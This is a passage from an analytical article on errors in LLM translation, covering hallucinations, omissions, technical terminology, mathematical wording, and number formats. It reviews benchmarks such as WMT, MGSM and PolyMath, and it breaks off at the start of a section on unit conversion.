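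Because an exercise is itself an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. "Name three causes of corrosion" might come back as a list of three causes in the target language. Someone comparing the two texts would catch this at once, but a hint in brackets or an extra line of code, such as GPT-4 added in Afrin's study, is easier to miss. A student cannot know that the hint did not come from the author.

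Invented text is much more common in languages for which models have seen little training material. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that English translations of medical conversations in Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, were often entirely made up. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports that for Sylheti, a language closely related to Bangla, annotators found invented or inconsistent content in about 13% to 17% of sampled sentences from five models.

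### The Alibaba study and its high rates

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University, found even higher rates, and for widely used languages. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, they tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 languages. GPT-4o-mini did best, with hallucinations in 33% of its translations. Most of the others had rates of up to about 58%, and the small Seed-X-PPO-7B reached 84%.

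These figures come from texts chosen for being difficult, so they do not show how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers started with about four million English texts and had Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each translate all of them. Three other models searched the roughly 16 million translations for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the suspicious ones. The final test contains 5,435 cases in which at least one of the four models had failed. GPT-4o-mini's 33% therefore means that it failed on a third of these cases, some of which were included because GPT-4o-mini itself had failed on them.

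The 5,435 confirmed cases are about 0.03% of the original translations. This is a minimum, because the search will have missed some. In the unselected material, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. The high rate for short texts is a reason not to split documents too finely, since a heading sent on its own is the kind of text most often affected.

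*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of a similar order, 0.127%, for a model trained specially for translation. Further training on examples of hallucinations reduced the rate to 0.005%.

Wu and colleagues counted four types of failure: invented additions, repetition, untranslated text and text in the wrong language. They did not count omissions. About two-thirds of the failures of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were text in the wrong language, typically Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese.

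Some of these outputs may be in the right language after all. In one of the paper's examples, a model was supposed to translate "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)" into Japanese. The researchers classed the output as Chinese, but the same characters would also pass as Japanese. Very short texts are often not enough to tell similar languages apart, which could explain part of the peak below 50 characters.

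### What simple counts catch

Some omissions are easy to detect by counting. The following exercise, invented for the purpose, has five conditions:

> Find the smallest four-digit number that meets all of these conditions:
>
> 1. It is divisible by 5.
> 2. It is not divisible by 4.
> 3. Its digits add up to 10.
> 4. No digit occurs more than once.
> 5. No two neighbouring digits differ by exactly 1.

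The answer is 1405. Suppose the translation omits condition 4 and renumbers the rest from 1 to 4. It reads just as well, but the answer is now 1135, which uses the digit 1 twice. A student who writes 1135 has solved the translated exercise correctly, but a teacher using the original answer key will mark it wrong.

The table shows how this and other losses affect four simple counts. Each line of the exercise is one segment, and the numbers are the 5, 4, 10 and 1 in the conditions. For simplicity, the last column assumes one target word for each of the 42 source words.

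| What is missing | New answer | Segments | List items | Numbers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1405 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 100% |
| Condition 3 | 1305 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 86% |
| Condition 4 | 1135 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 86% |
| "not" in condition 2 | 1360 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 98% |
| "neighbouring" in condition 5 | none exists | 6 | 5 | 4 | 98% |

Counting segments or list items exposes a missing condition. Comparing numbers helps only if the missing part contains one, and condition 4 doesn't. If all five conditions were one long sentence, there would be no list items to count and the number of segments wouldn't change, so only comparing lengths could reveal the loss of condition 4. Counting can't detect the missing "not" or "neighbouring". Without "neighbouring", the exercise has no solution, since four different digits of which no two differ by 1 add up to at least 12 (0, 2, 4 and 6), and a student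 may take a while to discover this.

A translation that is 86% as long as its source is not clear proof of an omission, because some languages need fewer words. In a 500-word worksheet, a six-word condition would make up only 1.2% of the text, so it is better to compare lengths segment by segment. Authors can also help by writing "these five conditions" in the introduction, so that even a reader without the source can notice if one is missing.

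The Pali study shows how such counts can fail. The four models returned all 1,700 passages, so a count of passages would have missed all 52 major omissions. Average length was also misleading, since Grok's translations were 6% longer than the human ones despite its 48 omissions, while Gemini's were 6% shorter and had at most four. Among the judged translations, length correlated only weakly with major errors (−0.12), partly because most of those errors, such as a wrong term, don't change the length.

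Software that pairs source and target sentences does more than count, but it also misses many omissions. When Wang, Ding and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the sentences from translations, their program reported 5.8% of sentences as unmatched, compared with 0.7% for the complete versions. Word-by-word matching can miss the omission of repeated lines. A basic method that Wastl and colleagues used for comparison looks for the most similar word anywhere in the translation, so if a warning appears three times in the source and once in the target, all three can match the one that remains. Their own method limits the search to the corresponding part of the document, which should make a missing repetition easier to find.

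## Technical terms in science, software, medicine and law

A wrong term barely changes the length of a translation and doesn't change the number of sentences or list items, so it can't be found by checking those counts, as a missing condition can. Usually, only someone who knows the subject in both languages will notice it.

### How terms go wrong

Many technical terms are ordinary words with a narrower meaning, and a model may translate them in their ordinary sense. It could make this mistake with "rectiliniu" in the Romanian olympiad problems.

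A model may also translate a term that specialists keep in English. Developers who want to add changes to a shared program open a "pull request", and many Spanish-speaking developers use the English term. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, warn that a general translation system may write "solicitud de extracción", which is understandable but isn't what these developers say. But GitHub, the best-known host for shared code, has used "solicitud de incorporación de cambios" in its Spanish documentation, so only the client can say which of the three terms is right for a given manual.

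Using two names for one thing can confuse a reader more than using one odd name. Liao and Melero describe an English car text with the phrase "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", which names the same part in British and American English. The glossary prescribed "klapa bagażnika" for both, but a smoother Polish version used both "klapa bagażnika" and "pokrywa bagażnika", which might lead a mechanic to look for two parts. CometKiwi, a program that estimates quality without a reference translation, nevertheless gave the smoother version a score 0.13 higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

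The reverse problem is that two source terms become one. The same glossary turned "a steel wheel (or steelie)" into the Polish for "a steel wheel (or steel wheel)", which is redundant but harmless. It is worse when the two terms mean different things, as in the invented sentence "The sensor has high precision but low accuracy." Precision means that repeated measurements agree with each other, and accuracy means that they are close to the true value. German speakers often use "Genauigkeit" for either, and a translation that uses it for both contradicts itself.

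Sometimes the target language has no settled term. *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods* (Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen, 2026) uses official Finnish glossaries in which many English entries are explanations coined for Finnish institutions. One entry is "presenting official of the Government", which a writer would probably shorten to "presenting official" in running text. Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, has several spelling traditions. According to *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), a model trained on all of them sometimes switches between them depending on the style of the source, so a correct word can still look wrong to some readers.

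### Making a model follow a glossary

The simplest method is to list the required translations in the prompt. A sample published by WMT for its 2026 terminology task has the Polish entries "wał rozrządu" for "camshaft" and "krzywka" for "cam". Polish nouns change form with their role in the sentence, so the model can't just copy the entries. In the sample translation, "wał rozrządu" appears as "wału rozrządu" and "wale rozrządu". Language models can usually handle these changes, but they may ignore an entry. Liao and Melero warn that a very long glossary makes it harder for a model to attend to the relevant entries.

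Many systems therefore search the glossary first and put only the matching entries in the prompt. Liao and Melero's system, built at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, splits a document at line breaks into chunks of about 500 words. For each chunk, it selects the entries whose source term appears in the text, either exactly or in another grammatical form. If the search misses an unusual form, the model never receives the entry. The search can also miss a term that the document shortens, since a search for "presenting official of the Government" won't find "presenting official". A search that matches only part of a long term may supply a translation that doesn't fit the full term.

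Developers can also train a model to use glossaries. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues describe two common ways of preparing the training sentences. One adds the target term after the source term ("The camshaft *wał rozrządu* controls the valves"), and the other replaces the source term with the target term ("The *wał rozrządu* controls the valves"). Replacement makes the model follow the glossary more strictly, because without the English word it can't easily fall back on its usual translation. If the inserted terms are in dictionary form and the target sentences contain the inflected forms, the model also learns to inflect them.

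Liao and Melero tested which training examples are worth using. They had an earlier version of their model translate medical sentences without a glossary and called a sentence "hard" if the model got at least one required term wrong. They then trained several versions of the model on the same amount of terminology data but with different shares of hard examples. In a test from English into German, Spanish and Russian, the models produced 78.7% of the required terms when the terminology data had no hard examples and 89.9% when it had only hard ones. Russian improved most, from 70.5% to 86.2%, although the terminology data contained no Russian.

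The 11-point gain somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because it comes from a comparison with training on easy examples alone, which nobody would do deliberately. A random selection reached 88.5%, and the filter improved on that by a little over one point. Liao and Melero argue that the filter would help more with texts that contain fewer hard terms, which is plausible but untested.

In *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models in two stages. The models first learned from translations with marked terms, then from a reward for using the right terms without spoiling the rest of the sentence. This raised term accuracy by at least 10 points for German and Spanish.

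A stricter method forces the term into the output. The translation program keeps several partial translations at once and tries each required term at every possible position to find where the model gives it the highest probability. This guarantees that the term appears, but it may be in the wrong place. A cruder version only prevents the model from stopping before it has written the term. If the term is improbable everywhere, the model may never stop.

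The last option is to check the finished translation and correct it. Liao and Melero had their model revise the segments that CometKiwi rated lowest. The model tended to remove repetitions, as a human editor would, and sometimes deleted a required term or replaced it with a synonym. They now accept a revision only if it raises the CometKiwi score and doesn't lower the number of correct terms in the document.

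### Why counting terms is misleading

Most tests measure term accuracy, the share of required terms that appear in the translation. An exact count accepts only the form in the glossary, while a lemmatised count first reduces every word to its dictionary form.

Suppose an electronics company has a German glossary with the entries "lead → Blei" and "terminal → Anschluss". "Blei" means the metal, but in the source sentence "Connect the red lead to the terminals", "lead" means a cable.

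| German translation | Exact count | Lemmatised count | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbinden Sie die rote Leitung mit den Anschlüssen. | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Verbinden Sie das rote Blei mit den Anschlüssen. | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No, it tells the reader to connect a red piece of metal |
| Verbinden Sie das rote Blei mit den Anschluss. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No, and the grammar is wrong as well |

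The only correct translation gets the lowest score in both counts. In the first column of scores, the worst translation gets full marks.

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues found this problem when they had people judge translations of 100 sentences from English into Finnish by five systems. Eighteen sentences contained invented brand names, each with an unrelated invented name as its required translation. The other 82 came from government and building glossaries, with entries that were selected automatically and often faulty. Term accuracy scores did not match people's judgements of whether the terms were correct. A language model's judgements matched them more closely, though not on every question.

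The same study found that forcing terms into the output worked less well than using either a model trained on terms or Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, with the terms in its prompt. The latter two methods can ignore a bad entry, which is an advantage here because most of the test sentences came with noisy glossaries. The difference might be smaller for a company with a short, carefully checked glossary.

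*TermJudge* (2026) proposes using another language model to judge every occurrence of a term in context instead of counting matches. This would reject "das rote Blei" if the judge identifies the sentence as being about a cable, but the result depends on how accurate the judge is in that field.

### The WMT terminology tasks

WMT ran terminology contests in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. In one part of the 2025 contest, systems translated single sentences from English into German, Spanish and Russian, and each sentence came with its own list of required terms. Liao and Melero report that the two top-ranked systems produced 99.1% and 98.2% of these terms. The test contains 1,589 term occurrences, so the better system missed about 14. Barcelona's entry that year reached 91.3%, and the model it released in 2026 reaches 94.0% on the same test.

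According to WMT, whole documents were much harder to translate than single sentences. The main 2026 track therefore used texts of about 2,000 words, from English into Polish (engineering and medicine) and from Spanish into Basque (engineering). Each glossary covered the whole collection, so many entries were irrelevant to any one document. A second track provided sample translations instead of a glossary, and systems had to work out the terms from them. This track also included financial texts from Chinese into English.

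The organisers asked for up to three translations of each text in the main track: one without a glossary, one with the proper glossary, and one with a random list of ordinary words from the text, such as "entire". The third version is a control, because a glossary reveals part of the reference translation, and any list of words from that translation might raise the score. If the technical glossary helps more than the random list, the extra gain comes from the terms themselves.

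Liao and Melero published the official results with the proper glossary for the eight of 22 systems with the best average term accuracy. The last column shows chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the human reference.

| Translation | Terms, English–Polish | Terms, Spanish–Basque | chrF++, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% | 100.0 |
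| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 75.3 |
| COZY (flash) | 94.4% | 96.3% | 74.4 |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 73.8 |
| COZY | 93.6% | 96.4% | 75.6 |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 95.2% | 94.3% | 73.1 |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 73.7 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 93.2% | 95.2% | 74.6 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 74.4 |

In Polish, five systems used the prescribed terms more often than the human translation did, but this is weak evidence that they knew the terms better. The human translator probably shortened some terms or avoided repeating them, which is normal in good writing but counts as an error here. A score of 100% is therefore not necessarily desirable, and differences of one or two points near the top are a poor measure of quality.

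In Basque, by contrast, every system scored below the human translation, and TaT, the best system for Polish terms, came last of the eight. A system that misses 5% of terms would make about five such errors in a document with 100 term occurrences, and whether that matters depends on the terms. These numbers measure only how well a system follows a glossary prepared by someone else, not how often a model picks the right term without one, as it must for most people who paste a document into a chatbot.

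### Results by field

*How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary language models with four that write out their reasoning first. DeepSeek-V3 marked the errors in the German-to-English translations and their severity. The first three columns of numbers are average penalties, so lower is better. The last two come from a separate test and show how often the models produced an expected term without a glossary.

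| Model | IT | Medicine | Law | Terms, Chinese–English | Terms, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.14 | 3.24 | 3.74 | 53.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.91 | 3.30 | 3.89 | 51.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.09 | 3.15 | 3.55 | 52.2% | 38.6% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 3.11 | 3.32 | 3.86 | 52.9% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2.92 | 3.30 | 3.88 | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 3.16 | 3.43 | 4.59 | 45.6% | 37.4% |
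| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3.15 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 52.7% | 37.6% |

Of the three fields in the table, all seven models received their highest penalties in law. Legal sentences tend to be long, which leaves more room for error, so this doesn't prove that legal language is harder word for word. The test also included the Koran and film subtitles. Across all fields, about half of the marked errors concerned accuracy, and 11% to 12% concerned terminology. The low term percentages are not error rates either, because models got no credit for correct synonyms.

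For **software**, *English Please* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) tested seven systems on translating 1,300 bug reports for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing code. Almost half the reports were in simplified Chinese. GPT-4o came first on all five automatic metrics, with a BLEU score of 49.3 against 45.9 for the runner-up, a Mistral model. DeepL and Amazon's translation service did worse than most language models. The study doesn't count errors, so it can't show whether GPT-4o got the terms right or merely wrote sentences that resembled the reference translations.

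The ranking also warrants caution because Patil and colleagues kept 141 reports that were already in English, which a system only has to copy. They also found that no system identified the source language correctly in more than 47% of cases, which is hard to believe for a collection with so much Chinese and may point to a problem with the labels or the scoring.

In **medicine**, the most detailed human annotation cited here is of output from older, dedicated translation systems. In *LLMs in Post-Translation Workflows*, Soler Uguet, Bane and colleagues (2024) had life-science translators check sentences from European Medicines Agency documents in German, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese. The translators changed 197 of 400 test translations. Mistranslation was the most common error, with 92 cases, of which 32% were critical and 44% major. Another 28 errors were language unsuited to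 the field, and about half of those were major or critical.

The translators marked only four errors as glossary errors, all of them minor. This count may leave out other terminology errors, because a translator may well mark the wrong name for a disease as a mistranslation. The study used one translator per language, so there was no second opinion on such choices. The translators also saw each sentence on its own, so they couldn't check whether a term stayed the same throughout a leaflet.

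For **law and official documents**, Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson built a terminology test from texts about the European Economic Area, through which much EU law applies in Iceland (*Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*). Icelandic has official terms for this material, so a translator can't choose just any reasonable synonym. Manual evaluation confirmed that the test can help people choose a translation system. To the researchers' surprise, an online service that was not among the best at general translation did well on these terms.

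The Nheengatu study examined legal text in a language with little training data. It inspected 40 translations of 20 segments by two small translation models and found 90 missed terms. Rarity was not the main reason, since only eight of the 60 different terms involved had occurred two times or fewer in training. Half of the 60 had occurred about ten times or more, which was apparently still not enough. The human reference was not always reliable either. In one place the source had "sixty" and the reference had "65", so a faithful translation would have lost points.

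Hints about the required terms helped these models. The researchers checked all 34 cases in which a hint changed whether the program found the term. Twenty-six were improvements, and in 24 of those the term also fitted the grammar of the sentence. Only one of the apparent losses was real.

A 2026 contest asked teams to find technical terms in English–Turkish translations of scientific texts and correct them using an expert glossary. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports that a specially trained model with four billion parameters beat the much more general GPT-5.2 in the full task. GGLab adds that models still fall well behind human experts at following expert terminology. A small model trained for one field can therefore be a better choice than a large general one, at least if someone has already compiled the glossary.

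### Reasoning and newer models

Ye and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that reasoning improves the translation of terms from Chinese into English but not from German. For Chinese, the best reasoning model is only 0.3 points ahead of the best ordinary one. The reasoning models are worse on average (51.1% against 52.3%), but lead by 0.6 points if o3-mini is excluded. For German, the ordinary models lead by half a point on average. Ye and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may interpret technical terms too freely, but differences this small don't need much explanation. On this evidence, turning on reasoning does not fix wrong terms, although all of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

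Newer models probably make fewer terminology errors in widely used languages. In Tencent's test, its newer model made these errors in clearly fewer translations than its predecessor, but still in more than one in six.

Scores on general tests can hide such weaknesses. *HardMTBench* (2026) reports that 22 systems scored within 7.9 points of each other on a standard Chinese–English test. On its own test of 10,000 difficult sentences from 12 fields, including law, healthcare and finance, the range of scores roughly doubled and some systems changed places in the ranking. Because the developers chose hard sentences, the results are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating everyday error rates.

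A higher general score doesn't guarantee more accurate terms. In the Nheengatu study, replacing a 600-million-parameter model with a 1.3-billion-parameter one raised the general score, chrF++, but left term accuracy unchanged. Longer training also raised chrF++, but term accuracy fell. Much larger models may behave differently, but anyone who switches to a new model should still recheck how it translates terms.

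The evidence also covers few languages. Ye and colleagues tested only English with German and Chinese, so their results can't show whether reasoning helps in Finnish, Polish or Turkish, where a term takes many grammatical forms. The WMT tests of 2025 and 2026 add Spanish, Russian, Polish and Basque, but mainly measure how well systems use a supplied glossary. None of these studies measured term accuracy in Arabic, Hindi or any African language.

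## Mathematical wording, numbers and units

In mathematical text, the answer often depends on words such as "not", "each" and "at least", and on numbers and units that seem to need no translation. A glossary can settle how to translate a technical term such as "camshaft", but it has no entries for these common words.

### Small words that change the answer

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators translated from English into ten languages. Developers use it to compare how well language models calculate in each language. The Google study *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that small errors in the problems had large effects.

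In one problem, a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price", and the buyer wants 16 glasses. The German version has "jedes weitere Glas" (each additional glass).

- English: 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64
- German: 1 × $5 + 15 × $3 = $50

For an even number n of glasses, the price is 4n dollars under the English wording and 3n + 2 dollars under the German wording. The two prices are equal when n = 2, so a worked example with two glasses would not reveal the error.

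The next table shows three more errors from the German MGSM. The figures are invented to show the effect.

| English wording | What the German means | Figures | Right answer | Answer from the German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many girls are *not* in the scouts? | How many girls are in the scouts? | 40 girls, 25 of them scouts | 15 | 25 |
| *round* to the nearest dollar | *round up* to the next dollar | a price of $3.20 | $3 | $4 |
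| *5 less* than a watermelon | *5 times less* than a watermelon | a watermelon at $20 | $15 | $4 |

All three German sentences are grammatical and sensible. In another problem, the translation changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday", which strictly speaking makes the question unanswerable. Most models still gave the expected answer, so Peter's team noticed the error only by reading the text.

Even people checking answers can confuse "5 less" with "5 times less". *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva et al., 2026), a mathematics test in 18 less widely used languages, lists the published answer to one English problem as wrong. In the problem, a neighbourhood has 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and twelve fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. The total is 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, which matches the published answer. The "corrected" answer, 195, would be right if there were twelve *times* fewer rabbits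 (180 ÷ 12 = 15). Whoever made the correction may have worked from a translation with this error.

"At least" is easy to mistranslate in a different way. If a student needs at least 50 points to pass and the translation says "more than 50", the result changes only for a student with exactly 50, who should pass but would fail under the translated rule.

A literal translation can be wrong because mathematicians use the word differently in the two languages. In English, a positive number is greater than zero, while in French mathematics "positif" includes zero. Suppose a problem asks how many ordered pairs of positive integers add up to 4. The answer in English is 3: (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). A French student who reads "entiers positifs" may also count (0, 4) and (4, 0) and answer 5, so the translator has to write "entiers strictement positifs".

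The source can also be ambiguous or conflict with its answer key. In one MGSM problem, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, which could mean 50 or 75. A translator who writes "twice as many" has chosen 50, possibly without noticing the ambiguity. In another problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, so she earns about $30,769. The answer key, however, fits only if she earns 30% less than he does, or $28,000. A translator who confused the two statements would make the problem match its key by mistake.

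Dedicated translation systems make similar mistakes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepL's translations of English test questions and linked translation errors to lower scores on such tests. In a Slovenian multiple-choice question, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time.

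### How often GPT-4o changed a problem

The most detailed figures for harder mathematics come from *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025), a test of 500 problems in 18 languages, with 125 problems at each of four levels. GPT-4o drafted translations from English into the other 17 languages. A mathematics expert listed the terms in the English problems that a translator must get right, at about 30 terms an hour. Revisers then checked each draft against the English and the list, and corrected about eight problems an hour. At that speed, the 375 problems above the easiest level would take one person about 47 hours per language.

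The revisers flagged content errors and fluency problems separately. Content errors were wrong terms, damaged formulas and anything else that affected the meaning. Fluency problems were sentences that made the logic hard to follow. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three upper levels, which run from university exercises to olympiad problems.

| Language | Problems with content errors | Problems with poor fluency |
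|---|---|---|
| French | 0–1.6% | 2.4–3.2% |
| Italian | 1.6–2.4% | 4.0–4.8% |
| Chinese | 4.8–6.4% | 7.2–13.6% |
| German | 7.2–9.6% | 6.4–14.4% |
| Portuguese | 8.8–16.8% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Japanese | 12.8–15.2% | 5.6–14.4% |
| Thai | 15.2–20.0% | 4.0–7.2% |
| Swahili | 15.2–20.0% | 10.4–15.2% |

The Thai translations show that fluency can be a poor guide to accuracy. At the top level, the reviser found content errors in 25 of 125 problems but poor fluency in only five, so at least 20 of the 25 problems with content errors must have read well enough.

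The differences between languages are harder to interpret. At the second-highest level, Portuguese has seven times as many content errors as Italian, but it seems unlikely that GPT-4o was seven times worse at Portuguese. Language specialists from a translation team revised the Italian and French, a graduate student revised the Portuguese, and native speakers who knew some mathematics revised the Swahili. Some revisers were probably stricter than others, or better at spotting a wrong term.

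A wrong term doesn't always change the answer, as with "array" and "sequence" in the Romanian problems, so Wang and colleagues are too harsh in treating every problem with a content error as unusable. The error rates are still high enough to matter. An unrevised Swahili exam with ten such problems would contain one or two with a content error.

At the easiest level, the team mostly reused existing translations, including those from MGSM. GPT-4o translated these word problems only into Indonesian, Italian and Malay, and the revisers found no content errors in the 375 drafts.

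### Counts from 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there is little comparable evidence for newer models. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 translate mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. Human checkers judged 97 of 100 French translations and 95 of 100 Greek ones accurate. With samples this small, the true error rate could be about 1% to 9% in French and 2% to 11% in Greek. The French result is no better than GPT-4o's in PolyMath, but the problems and checkers differed, so this doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

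Many of these problems were also deliberately made unsolvable, by removing a necessary condition or adding a contradictory one, to test whether models notice. The translator has to preserve the defect, and a model that corrected it would make the problem useless for that test.

*PluraMath* gives the number of problems that revisers changed, out of 500 in each language. For DeepL, this was 14 in Ukrainian, 27 in Greek, 427 in Polish and all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh. For Gemini, it was 126 in Amharic, 179 in Turkish and 496 in Chuvash. For a model specialised in Indian languages, it was fewer than ten each in Hindi and Odia. A change could correct grammar, a formula or the content, so these counts are not error rates. Translation into Ukrainian was also easier because DeepL worked from Russian, a closely related language. Even so, the gap between 14 and 427 is so large that the Polish reviser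 probably also changed more out of preference.

Losing a single detail in translation can ruin a problem. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes translations that reduced a clause to "13 puppies", omitting the attribute that identified which puppies to count. In the same benchmark, one translation defect caused the only two accuracy scores of 0%, in Bengali and Chinese. A human reviewer of one of the Chinese answers concluded that the model had correctly solved the problem it was given.

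### Errors in professional translations

The MGSM errors matter beyond school mathematics because people made them, and many scores used to judge machine translation depend on human references.

Peter and colleagues investigated why GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the MGSM problems in English but only 80.0% in French, a language it handles well. Part of the gap came from the questions, and the rest came from the program that marked the answers. This program used a script from the data science contest platform Kaggle that deleted all commas, took the last number after the word for "answer", and treated a full stop as a decimal point. These rules work for English, but French and German writers use other separators.

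| Answer as written | Meaning | Original script | Revised script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2000 (English) | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | 2000 (German) | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | 2000 (French) | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,00 | 18 (French price) | 1800 | 18 |
| 2,5 | 2.5 (French or German) | 25 | 25 |

The revised script removes two zeros after a final comma or point, then deletes all separators. It still converts 2,5 to 25, but this doesn't matter for MGSM because every answer is a whole number.

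Because the team tested each change on its own, we can separate the two causes. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Questions | Marking script | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Original | Revised | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 points |
| Corrected | Revised | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

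Revising the script alone narrows the gap by 10 points, and correcting the questions alone narrows it by 6. Marking errors therefore accounted for more than half of GPT-5's apparent weakness in French.

French is the extreme case. In German, the new answer-reading script made no difference to GPT-5's score, but correcting the questions raised it from 93.6% to 99.6%. In Bengali, the script made the most difference for Google's Gemma 3 27B, because that model often wrote its answers in Bengali digits. Its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the script could read those digits.

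With the revised script, correcting the questions let GPT-5 solve 15 more problems in German, 21 more in French and 22 more in Japanese. Not all of these problems had translation errors, because the team also reworded 22 unclear English questions, after which GPT-5 solved five more in English. Subtracting those five leaves 10 to 17 problems per language. As a rough estimate, faults in the professional translations caused GPT-5 to get 4% to 7% of the problems wrong.

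The human translators had one attempt at each problem, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro could have several, with a test after each, so the results do not show that machines translate such problems better than people. When most of the strong models failed on a problem, Gemini translated it again and checked that all the facts were still there, and the models tried the new version. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the English. The scores are close to 100% partly because the team kept revising problems until models could solve them.

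Some errors in the human translations also remained after later checks. Hämmerl and colleagues found them in *PolyMath*, which had taken many of its easiest problems from MGSM. A German problem has "35 Wochen pro Woche" (35 weeks per week) where the English has 35 hours. In a Russian problem, an employee earns $600 a month and gets three yearly rises of 10% of the initial salary. The answer to the English version is the annual salary, 12 × $780 = $9,360. The Russian version leaves out "annual", so a student could reasonably answer $780 and get no marks.

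Human translations are therefore a risky standard for mathematical text unless someone has checked them too. A faithful machine translation can lose points when it is scored against a faulty reference, as with the "65" in the Nheengatu study. A better check is to have a competent person solve the translated problem without seeing the answer key, although a solver who guessed as well as the models did would still miss the "Thursday" that should have been "Tuesday".

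### Separators, digits and large numbers

Translation models have to write numbers correctly as well as read them. Kaye (2026) warns in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* that copying a number such as 123.456 unchanged from English into German makes it wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Kaye tested five small models on sentences from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary. Each number could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. The table shows the share of these points earned when the prompt was a simple request for a translation.

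| Model | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (general) | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2 7B (general) | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| TowerInstruct 7B (translation) | 74.0% | 66.5% |
| SalamandraTA 7B (translation) | 43.1% | 30.4% |
| SalamandraTA 2B (translation) | 22.0% | 36.5% |

The general models scored higher than those trained for translation. However, the SalamandraTA scores are so low that problems with the prompts or the scoring may partly explain them. All five models are small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so the results are weak evidence of how large commercial models perform.

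Stating the format rules in the prompt raised the average score for numbers, dates and times from 50.3% to 53.3%. Kaye calls the improvement statistically significant, but it met the paper's own threshold (p below 0.0083) only when the prompt also specified British English and the German of Germany (p = 0.004, compared with p = 0.011 otherwise). The rules didn't help the best model, Qwen3 4B, with numbers. Its score for translation into German went from 92.2% to 91.7%.

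Chinese poses a different difficulty because it groups large numbers by ten thousand (*wàn*) and a hundred million (*yì*). To translate 3.5 *yì*, a model has to convert it to 350 million, and it can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, found error rates of up to 20% with such units for Llama 3.1 8B. European languages can also cause errors because similar words may stand for different numbers. The German "Billion", for example, means a trillion, while the English "billion" is "Milliarde" in German.

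According to Kaye's summary, Tang's team had the most success when the model translated only the numbers in a separate step. Kaye tried a similar step using a date-reading program instead of the model, and the average fell to 26.9%. Handling numbers separately can evidently help, but a poor script does worse than the model alone.

Translation can also change the digits themselves. Bengali, for example, has its own set, and its 4 (৪) looks much like a Western 8. A Bengali text can use either set, but readers may misread numbers in a document that mixes them.

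Comparing the numbers in source and target is an obvious safeguard, but a loose comparison misses errors. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) translated mathematics problems with Gemini and GPT models and discarded any translation that contained less than 80% of the source numbers. A problem with five numbers could lose one and still pass. A stricter threshold would catch that error, but not the one in the glass problem, where the German keeps all the numbers but gets the price wrong.

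### When changing a unit breaks the calculation

Translators often adapt units for local readers, which can be harmless in a calculation or make it wrong. In one invented problem, students must work out how long a cyclist takes to ride 30 miles at 12 miles per hour.

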